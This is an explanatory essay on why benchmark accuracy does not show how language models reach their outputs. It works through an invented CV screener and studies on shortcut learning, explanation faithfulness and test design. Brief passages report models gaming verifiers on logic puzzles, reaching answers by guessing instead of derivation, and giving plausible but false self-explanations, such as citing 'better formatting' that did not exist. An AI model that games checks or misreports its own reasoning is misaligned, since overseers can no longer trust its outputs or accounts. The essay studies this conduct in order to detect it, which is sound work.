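# Interpretability of language models as a requirement beyond benchmark accuracy

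## What a benchmark score measures and what an explanation adds

Interpretability, the degree to which people can learn why a computer system behaves as it does, is a separate quality from accuracy. A language system is any program that takes in text and returns a label, a score or more text, from a small program that sorts email to the large language model behind a chatbot. Developers mostly compare these systems by benchmark accuracy, the share of items in a fixed test set on which the system gives the answer marked as correct. A system can score very well while nobody, including its developers, can say why it gave a particular answer. Anyone who wants to use such a system on job applications or medical notes has to decide whether its accuracy is enough and, if it isn't, whether the available explanations are any good.

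### How a system gets its score

Developers start with a collection of examples whose answers they already know, and they usually split it at random into training data, which the system learns from, and a held-out test set, which it doesn't see until training is over. They then run the system on the test set and count how many of its answers are correct. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the common metrics need only the system's predictions and the correct labels. Developers can therefore use the same metric to compare two systems that work in completely different ways, but the score doesn't show how either of them works.

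In an invented example, a system called the screener reads a CV and a job advert and recommends "invite" or "reject". Its developers collected one employer's past applications, each with a recruiter's original decision, and held out 1,000 of them at random. The screener matched the recruiter's decision on 920 of those, so its benchmark accuracy is 92%.

The 92% score supports a limited claim about the future. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a kind of contract about average performance on new data from the same source. If the same mix of people keeps applying to the same employer, and the same recruiters keep deciding, the hypothetical screener's decisions should keep matching theirs about 92% of the time. That figure is uncertain because of chance, and with 1,000 test items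 the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 90% to 94%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A score also means little without a baseline to compare it with. If the recruiters had turned down 800 of the 1,000 applicants, a program that rejected everybody would score 80%. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a CV matcher that recruiters now use. Its model reproduced 88.6% of the reference labels, which a large language model had supplied. Always giving the most common label would have reproduced 60.6%.

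### What 92% leaves open

The invented screener rejected one applicant whom the recruiter had also rejected, so the test counts her case as a success, one of the 920 matches. The test records only the two decisions, "reject" and "reject", so neither she nor the employer can tell from it which part of her CV led to the result.

A recruiter cannot tell from a single relevance score whether a candidate ranks low because of a skill gap, a seniority mismatch or a missing certificate, so Chekin and colleagues' matcher returns separate values for eight dimensions of fit. This is more informative, but a recruiter who sees only a partial match on seniority still doesn't know what in the CV produced it.

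The score also doesn't show how the system will treat other applicants. An average can hide poor performance in one part of a test. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in the invented test had taken a career break. The screener could agree with recruiters on only 60 of them and on 860 of the other 900, and still score 920. Chekin and colleagues found a similar imbalance across dimensions rather than people. Their deployed model matched 888 of 927 values that recruiters had recorded (95.8%), but only 86 of 120 on seniority (71.7%).

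New applicants may also differ from the old ones, which can make the held-out score more misleading. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. The models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that imitated conditions in use. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out accuracy often overestimates how well language systems perform.

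The hypothetical screener's 92% measures agreement with recruiters, but an employer presumably wants good hires. Bean and colleagues call the link between a test and what it should measure construct validity. In recruitment, that link is weak. Zhao and Wei (2026) note in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that recruiters disagree with one another, that their criteria may be vague, and that their judgements may perpetuate past inequities. Agreement with recruiters can also overstate how well the system performs. Chekin and colleagues say their 95.8% is not an independent measure of accuracy, because recruiters saw the value the system gave before they confirmed or changed it.

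Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tried to test models without relying on recruiters' decisions for the right answer. They had language models write CVs to match real job adverts, then added or removed qualifications so that one CV in each pair was stronger by design. When the two CVs differed by a single qualification, the best of nine models, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the stronger one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% to 50%, mostly because it often did not pick either CV. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test design matters more than the ranking because it measures whether a model picks the better-qualified candidate, which is something an employer wants, rather than whether it imitates past decisions. However, the rate of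 correct choices was 9 percentage points lower on average when the models were given real CVs.

An explanation directly addresses only one of these problems, why the applicant was unsuccessful. It can help indirectly with the other two. If the employer learns that the invented screener marks people down for career breaks, it can ask whether that rule would make sense for other jobs, and whether it wants such a rule at all. Lipton uses hiring to make the general point that an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality together, but nobody knows how to turn ethics and legality into a number that a system can optimise. Further testing may answer the question about other applicants as well as an explanation would, or better.

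### What counts as an explanation

Researchers do not agree on what interpretability means. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human, but concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Lipton goes further and argues that the term covers several ideas. These include transparency, where a person can grasp how the model works, and after-the-fact explanation, which may convey something useful about an output without revealing the mechanism. Lipton observes that human decision-makers offer only the second kind. A recruiter, for example, can give reasons for a rejection, but nobody can inspect the brain that produced it.

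In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) distinguish an interpretability method, which extracts an insight from a system, from an explanation, which also communicates that insight to someone in terms the person understands. By this definition, a table of importance scores on a developer's screen is a method's output but not yet an explanation. Some authors also distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability", but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the words interchangeably, which is simplest for practical purposes.

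We can define an explanation as a statement of why a system gave an output, in terms its audience can understand. The definition includes the audience because a developer, a recruiter and an applicant can understand different things and ask different questions. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern a system's general patterns. A rejected applicant needs a local explanation, while an employer worried about bias needs both kinds.

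### Three kinds of explanation for one CV

Suppose the applicant in the invented example is applying to be a payroll administrator, and the advert asks for experience with payroll software. Her CV lists five years of it, up to 2024, and then the line "2024–2026: career break". The screener outputs "reject". An explanation of that output could take any of these forms.

- **Highlights** mark or score the input words that mattered most to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the usual form as a list of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). On this CV the darkest marking falls on "career break".
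- **Self-explanations** are accounts of its reasons that the model itself writes. Here the screener adds a sentence: "The applicant does not show recent experience with payroll software." A chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, belongs to the same family. In this case the steps might note that the advert asks for payroll software, then that her last payroll job ended in 2024, then that her skills may be out of date.
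- **Accounts drawn from the model's internals** start from the numbers a model computes between reading the text and giving its answer. A researcher might find a pattern in those numbers that appears whenever a CV contains an employment gap, and report that the pattern was strong for this applicant and pushed the output towards "reject".

In this invented case, the highlights and the internal account point to the break, while the self-explanation points to stale skills. "Stale skills" could be a politer way of describing the break, a different reason, or a phrase the model produces because recruiters often write it. Reading the self-explanation more carefully will not show which of these is true.

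A sentence that the model writes after "reject" cannot have contributed to the rejection. A chain of thought comes before the answer and could have shaped it, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

The forms also differ in how easy they are to understand. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) compare a highlighted film review with a one-sentence explanation of the same classification. The sentence is usually easier to understand because it can use abstract concepts, while highlights can only point at words, but they think it may reflect the model less accurately. In practice, researchers tend to favour explanations that are easy to understand. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers and found that nearly half of those from outside language research used natural language explanations, while few explained internal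 components.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Three separate qualities make an explanation good, and people often confuse them. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to people. Utility is how much it helps someone do a task, such as catching an error.

Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the easiest kind to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component trained to write explanations from human examples. Its text will sound like human reasoning, but it may have no connection to the model's own processing. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise counts an explanation as plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Castleman and colleagues found that when models chose between equally qualified candidates,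 some justified the choice by the winner's "better formatting", although the two CVs had similar formatting. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge would act on it.

A faithful but implausible explanation looks like a malfunction. Suppose the highlights on another CV in the invented example mark the applicant's postcode. A recruiter might dismiss that as nonsense, but if the postcode did drive the output, the highlight reveals a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data without being a good reason for it. This explanation is more useful to the employer than one that merely sounds sensible.

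An explanation can also be faithful but useless. Madsen and colleagues give the example of printing every weight in the model, which is complete but wouldn't help an applicant. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a subtler version of this problem for explanations drawn from a model's internals. One program turns the model's internal state into text, and another reconstructs the state from the text. The reconstruction could succeed because the two programs use a private code, in which ordinary words stand for directions in the model's internal space. A human reader would then learn nothing from the text, even though it preserves the information.

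Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which an explanation is useful without being faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the highlights that look sensible and doubt the ones that look silly, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. If the hypothetical screener worked this way, the recruiter would catch more mistakes, but the rejected applicant would receive a made-up reason. Whether that is acceptable depends on who the explanation is for.

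### Why approval is not evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no one should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with reasons that humans wrote fails for a related reason, since it rewards the model for appearing to think as people expect, even though a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should look wrong.

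If 50 recruiters approve of the sentence about payroll software, the hypothetical employer learns that recruiters find it convincing, but not whether the career break caused the rejection. A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour or its internals, and an unfaithful explanation has to be able to fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires this last condition. It notes that some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones, so that output cannot be describing anything the model has learned.

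An explanation should not have to be perfectly faithful to the model. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Sun adds that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is indirect and rests on assumptions.

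### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real job. For the invented screener, recruiters would work through applications with and without explanations, and researchers would count how many wrong recommendations the recruiters caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with a demanding baseline, explanations written by humans. This level gives the most direct evidence of whether explanations help, but it is slow and expensive, and Madsen and colleagues report that researchers who work on language systems rarely attempt it.

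Human-grounded evaluation still uses people, who need not be experts, but gives them a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. Or they might see a CV with its explanation and predict whether the screener's output was "invite" or "reject", or say what would have to change in the CV to reverse the result. These prediction tasks fit Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because researchers check the answers against what the system does instead of asking participants for their opinion of the explanation.

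Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few words it highlights. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human studies have shown that the stand-in corresponds to something people need. They also allow it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

Madsen and colleagues use the same label more narrowly, for measures of faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects the model. A vendor who reports that an explanation tool "scores well on automatic measures" may therefore mean that its explanations are short or that they are accurate, and a buyer has to ask which. The buyer should also ask whether any "users" in the vendor's study were simulated, because Madsen and colleagues warn that replacing human participants with a program makes the results too optimistic.

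## Checking what a high score may hide

A system can reach a high score by using either the ability its developers meant to test or a shortcut. Four checks help distinguish the two. The easiest is to remove part of the input and see how much the score drops. The second is to test the system on items where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the third is to change one detail of an input at a time. Examining explanations of individual outputs comes last because it takes a person's time and the explanations may be wrong.

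### Two models with the same score

Suppose the employer in the invented example is choosing between two versions of the screener, model A and model B. In the past, recruiters invited most applicants who belonged to a certain trade association and rejected most others. Predicting the recruiter's decision only from whether a CV names the association gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 test CVs and the wrong answer for the other 100. Model A relies heavily on the name, while model B uses the qualifications.

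| Invented test results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 CVs where the name points to the right answer | 882 correct (98%) | 828 correct (92%) |
| 100 CVs where it points to the wrong answer | 38 correct (38%) | 92 correct (92%) |
| All 1,000 CVs | 920 correct (92%) | 920 correct (92%) |
| Expected accuracy if the name is informative on only half of CVs | 68% | 92% |

The benchmark cannot distinguish the two models. Suppose the association then opens its membership to anyone who pays, and its name points to the right answer on only half of new CVs. If each model stays as accurate as before within each group, model A's accuracy falls to 68%, the average of its 98% and 38% in the two groups, while model B's stays at 92%.

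More generally, if the name is helpful on a share *p* of CVs, model A's accuracy in per cent is 98*p* + 38(1 − *p*), or 38 + 60*p*. Model A therefore scores higher than model B whenever *p* is above 0.9. If the hypothetical test set had contained 950 CVs with a helpful name instead of 900, model A would have scored 95%, and the employer would probably have bought the worse model.

### Removing part of the input

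Natural language inference is a standard research task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone should not be enough to decide. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the second sentence. On SNLI, a large dataset built mostly from photo captions, the classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

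The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers read a first sentence and wrote three second sentences, one for each answer. For a contradiction, many used a word like "nobody" or "never". For an implied sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Sentences that were neither tended to be longer because the workers added a detail or a reason. The words "animals" and "outdoors" became clues that a sentence was implied, probably because an example in the workers' instructions used them in an implied sentence.

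In the invented example, the employer could train a small program on only the membership line of each CV. It would score 90%, compared with 80% for a program that rejects everybody. This would be a clear warning about the test set, because it would show that a model can nearly match the screener's score without reading about anyone's qualifications. But the warning applies equally to models A and B, so it doesn't show which of them uses the name.

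Having a language model write the test items does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found clues to the answer in a single sentence in both model-written and human-written inference data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models may share writing habits. Tests that use model-written CVs, like Castleman and colleagues', need the same check.

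### Testing where the shortcut fails

To see whether full models used the clues, Gururangan and colleagues sorted the test items by whether the one-sentence classifier had got them right. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the SNLI items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those the classifier got wrong. The model's overall score of 86.5% hid this difference. Its score on the second group was still far better than chance, so the clues explained only part of its success.

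Sorting works only if the existing data contain enough items where the shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote new items instead. They suspected that models treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it.

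McCoy and colleagues built their test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates covering the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. They filled each template 1,000 times. The rule being tested gives the right answer on items from half of the templates and the wrong answer on the rest. They then tested several models, including BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which was one of the strongest language models of its time. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. Guessing would score 50% on HANS, where BERT scored at least 95% on items where the rules worked but only 4% to 16% on items where they failed.

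A score far below chance is good evidence of a shortcut. If the sentences had merely been hard for BERT, it should have made mistakes in both directions, as people did. Crowd workers scored 75% when the first sentence implied the second and 77% when it didn't, whereas BERT almost always answered that the first implied the second. BERT's average over all of HANS would have been about 55%, which looks like guessing, so even a test built to detect shortcuts can mislead if its designers report only the total.

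Another way to make a shortcut fail is to balance the clue so that it points to each answer equally often. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a system reads a claim and a reason and picks which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three percentage points below the average for untrained people.

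BERT still reached 71% when it saw only the two connecting statements, without the claim or the reason. One clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of items. Picking that statement was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every test item with the claim reversed, which made the other statement correct and cancelled out all such clues. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is hard to dispute for this dataset, although its 1,210 training examples gave BERT little to learn from.

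Developers can sometimes train a shortcut away. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT got almost every HANS item right and did no worse on MultiNLI. But when they left certain sentence types out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on some of them. In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) found that models still showed a bias after she rebalanced the training data to reduce it, and traced this to side effects of the rebalancing on more complex patterns.

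For the invented screener, the employer would pick out the 100 CVs on which relying on the association's name would give the wrong answer. Model A gets 38 of them right and model B gets 92, a gap much too large to be chance, even with only 100 CVs. If the vendor then retrains model A to ignore the name, the employer should repeat the test, preferably with other associations too.

### Changing one thing at a time

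The tests so far need a correct answer for every item. A tester can also compare a system's outputs on two versions of the same input, which often requires no correct answers. CheckList, the testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, takes this idea from software testing and combines three types of test. The first uses simple sentences with obvious answers. The second makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city with another. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

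"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports tests of commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another changed Google's rating for 20.8% of tweets, and adding a negative sentence such as "You are lame" made its rating more positive for 34.6%. All three services failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

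One test of a question-answering version of BERT is closer to hiring. The model read sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to name the doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was. For "secretary" the pattern was reversed. The model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. These models date from 2019 or earlier, and the rates depend on the sentence templates, so they are not the error rates a customer would see. Still, the difference between the two versions is hard to explain without a gender stereotype.

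The employer would add or delete the association's name on the invented CVs, leave everything else unchanged and count how often each model's recommendation changes. Model A's recommendations would change often and model B's hardly at all. The employer can run this test without asking recruiters who deserved an interview, but somebody has to decide that the name shouldn't matter. If the association admitted only people who had passed a payroll exam, some changes would be reasonable and the name might not be a shortcut.

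### Looking at explanations of individual outputs

An explanation can expose a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for. The best-known example is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which examined a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. The paper explained individual outputs with LIME, a method that deletes words from a text and records how the output changes. For one message, the words it highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

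The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how much this mattered. The classifier got only 57.3% right. A second version, trained after they removed many of the irrelevant words by hand, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by benchmark accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one after seeing how both classifiers' decisions were explained for about six messages.

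The same researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, and showed its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped, although nearly half of the students had already mentioned snow without them.

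A single reassuring explanation isn't enough to justify trusting a classifier. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a similar classifier that separated messages about electronics from messages about encryption with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME highlighted "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper describes as relevant and credible. For another, the highlighted words were uninformative. Even the credible set is doubtful, because Netcom was an internet provider and "sternlight" looks like the surname of a frequent poster, which is another kind of clue that wouldn't carry over to new text.

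If the employer in the invented example read highlights for a few dozen of model A's decisions, it would probably see the association's name marked repeatedly. That would give it a reason to run the test that adds and deletes the name, if it hadn't already.

### Shortcuts in current models

Recent studies show that newer, much larger models than BERT also take shortcuts, though the shortcuts are often more sophisticated.

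Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, repeated the removal check on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal judges. He hid the question and showed the models only the four options, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3%. He then removed every question that Haiku could usually answer this way and tested other models on the remaining 8,128. Most of the 18 models scored about what their bias towards certain positions, such as the first option, would predict, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Filtering a test with one model therefore doesn't protect it against a stronger one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, instead uses a majority vote of three strong models, which reduces the noise from any single model but may not solve this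 problem.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't necessarily cheating. One exam question asks what children under 14 may do on their own. The right option mentions "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong one mentions "various" everyday transactions. Someone who knows the civil code could spot the wrong wording without reading the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models sometimes work out the missing question from the options. Success without the question shows only that the model didn't need it, not that the model ignores the question when it is present. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on a sample of the filtered questions when shown them in full.

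Changing the input also reveals shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models had learned to associate certain sentence structures with certain topics and did worse when the pairing changed, though it didn't test models that reason step by step. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved problems in a fixed format but failed when researchers shuffled the premises. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) used tests of this kind to detect models taking shortcuts on logic puzzles, including some from the GPT-5 family.

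A correct answer to a hard science problem can come from a shortcut too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct solutions that relied on guessing, searching or recalling a formula where the problem calls for a derivation. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162 and tried nearby numbers until the product matched. Across 11 models, the share of correct answers that came from such shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions on textbook problems and 37.4% on the hardest set.

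Those percentages are rough because they come from a panel of language models that agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified, so Ren and colleagues treat their rates as minimums. That is doubtful for the best models, because the panel also wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered valid, and such errors could account for a rate as low as 8%. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

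Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the score is used for. Someone who wants the six primes can check the answer by multiplying them together. An employer can't check a rejection that way, and a shortcut that worked on old CVs may fail on new ones. Newer models don't always use fewer shortcuts. Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts became less common with each successive GPT and Gemini version they tested, but Claude Opus 4.8 used them more often than Opus 4.7.

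### How test design changes the score

Two scores for the same model can differ widely even when the model takes no shortcut, because the testers counted different things or ran the test differently. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave models 2,576 medical questions, first with answer options and then without. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop is expected, since options rule out most possible answers and allow lucky guesses. Removing the options also widened the larger models' lead over smaller ones from the same provider, from 10.1 points to 13.4. A doctor's question rarely comes with four options, so the lower score is probably closer to what a doctor would experience.

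Small changes to a multiple-choice test can also affect scores. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance elsewhere only if the models reasoned before seeing the options. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that scores fell for 28 models, large and small, when "none of the above" was the right answer. Students also do worse on such questions, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the models lack the knowledge or reason differently from people.

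Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an honest "I don't know". How often a model declines to answer depends partly on its instructions. With ordinary instructions, the three strong models in the experiment by Ren and colleagues always answered. With the strictest instructions against shortcuts, which also allowed them to give up, they gave up on 22.5% of problems. An employer would care whether a model gave a wrong answer or none. Two versions of the invented screener could both have a benchmark accuracy of 92%, each getting 920 of 1,000 CVs right, while one made 80 wrong decisions and the other passed all 80 uncertain cases to a recruiter.

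A model's settings can change its score even when the questions stay the same. Ovcharov ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on a setting that limits how much it reasons before answering. On a sample of 385 exam items with the question text hidden, the model scored about 6 percentage points higher on its default setting, though the sample is small and the true gap could be about 2 to 10 points. A buyer should ask which settings produced a score and whether its own settings will match.

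### What explanations add to better tests

Better tests uncovered most of the faults described here. Ovcharov, and Gururangan, McCoy, Niven and their colleagues, showed that scores were misleading without explaining any outputs. Even in the newsgroup case, counting how often each word appeared in each group could have revealed that "Posting" appeared almost always in the atheism group. An employer with a limited budget should therefore start with tests.

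But somebody has to think of each test. McCoy and colleagues suspected the word-overlap rule before they built HANS, and a model with a different shortcut could have passed it. Ribeiro and colleagues found evidence that people struggle to think of tests on their own. They gave 18 people with experience of language technology two hours to find faults in a version of BERT. Those who worked unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 serious faults, while those given a short list of abilities to test, such as handling negation or names, wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5. Adding software that generated large numbers of test sentences raised the number of serious faults found only slightly, to 6.2. Prompting helped experts too. The Microsoft team behind one of the commercial services had already tested it extensively, but found many previously unknown faults in a five-hour session with CheckList.

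Explanations can also suggest what a particular model may be relying on. A word count on the invented employer's CVs would turn up many words that go with an invitation, including sensible ones like "payroll". The list would be identical for models A and B, because both learned from the same CVs. Highlights could show that model A responds to the association's name and model B doesn't, and a buyer could use them without access to the training data. The employer should then check this by changing the name, since the highlights might be misleading.

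Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations belong in quality checks because testers usually can't anticipate every way a model might fail. Serrano similarly argues that if people could write everything they wanted from a model into a test set, they could simply run the test, but that they can't do this for complex tasks. These arguments leave open whether better testing could make explanations unnecessary in principle.

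Explanations can also miss patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that highlighting parts of a photograph can't explain a model that labels every sepia picture "retro", because the colour is everywhere. Text has similar properties, such as length. In the sentence-pair data, the length of the second sentence was a useful clue, but highlighting words would not have revealed it. If the invented screener favoured long CVs, a recruiter could miss the pattern however many highlights they read, while a program given only the word count would expose it in minutes.

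## Deciding whether the system needs an explanation

Testing finds many faults with less effort than explanations do, and explanations can mislead, so an organisation should know why it wants an explanation. Whether it needs one depends mainly on what else would reveal a bad output, and on who would be affected if nothing revealed it.

### When a computer checks every step

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November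 2026).

Explaining how Claude works would give no further reason to believe this theorem. Even if Claude reached a step by a lucky guess or for a terrible reason, Lean accepts the step only if it follows from the earlier ones. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they do that by reading it. Someone who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true needs a readable account of the proof, not an account of Claude.

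Few language systems produce output that a computer can check so completely. A program's tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A bilingual reader can check a translation, but the person who needed it usually can't. Anyone can check a summary by reading the whole document, but the summary was meant to save them that work. The employer using the invented screener discovers some bad invitations at interview, but it can't identify wrong rejections because it never sees how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

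### Goals that no score fully covers

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they have not been able to specify everything they want from a system. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which people can measure and reason about. The hypothetical screener's score has an uncertainty range of 90% to 94%, which a larger test set would narrow. But a million more CVs labelled with recruiters' decisions wouldn't settle whether agreeing with recruiters amounts to hiring well, which is a matter of incompleteness.

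A goal can be incomplete in several ways. Testers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An employer may guard against the biases it has thought of and miss others. The goal of a clinical program may be to control cholesterol, and leave out whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict and need settling case by case. A scientist may want knowledge, which nobody knows how to score.

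Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. On this view, high stakes alone don't create a need for explanations. They think aircraft collision avoidance systems can do without them, as can ad servers and machines that sort mail by postcode.

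The argument is convincing about when a score is not enough, but less convincing about what to add. An employer that wants to hire well could follow up on the people it hires, or run the tests described earlier, before asking for any explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one way to make the gaps visible, and Lipton suggests that better performance measures could close some of them.

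Lipton also separates several aims that people often conflate when they ask for interpretability, including trust. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, sufficient accuracy should provide it, and an explanation is unnecessary. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might provide it without improving decisions. Trust can also depend on which cases a model gets wrong. Relying on a model that errs only where people also err is no worse than relying on people, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs human supervision.

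Some people want clues about causes, which they must test by experiment. Others want information that helps them make their own decision, such as similar past cases. People who want fair treatment need reasons specific enough to be proved wrong, and a way to change the decision if those reasons are wrong. A single explanation is unlikely to serve all these aims, so a buyer who asks only for "an explainable system" has not said what the explanation is for.

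Lipton's most persuasive example shows how using a model can change the conditions it learned from. Researchers trained a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. This matched the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Predicting a lower risk for them would still have improved the model's score on a held-out test. A doctor who learned that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably have questioned it immediately.

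### People who have to live with the decision

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases that right on the needs of people affected by a decision. When people can't realistically avoid an institution, they need "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities that lets them influence its rules, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. They can't do any of these well without knowing the rules.

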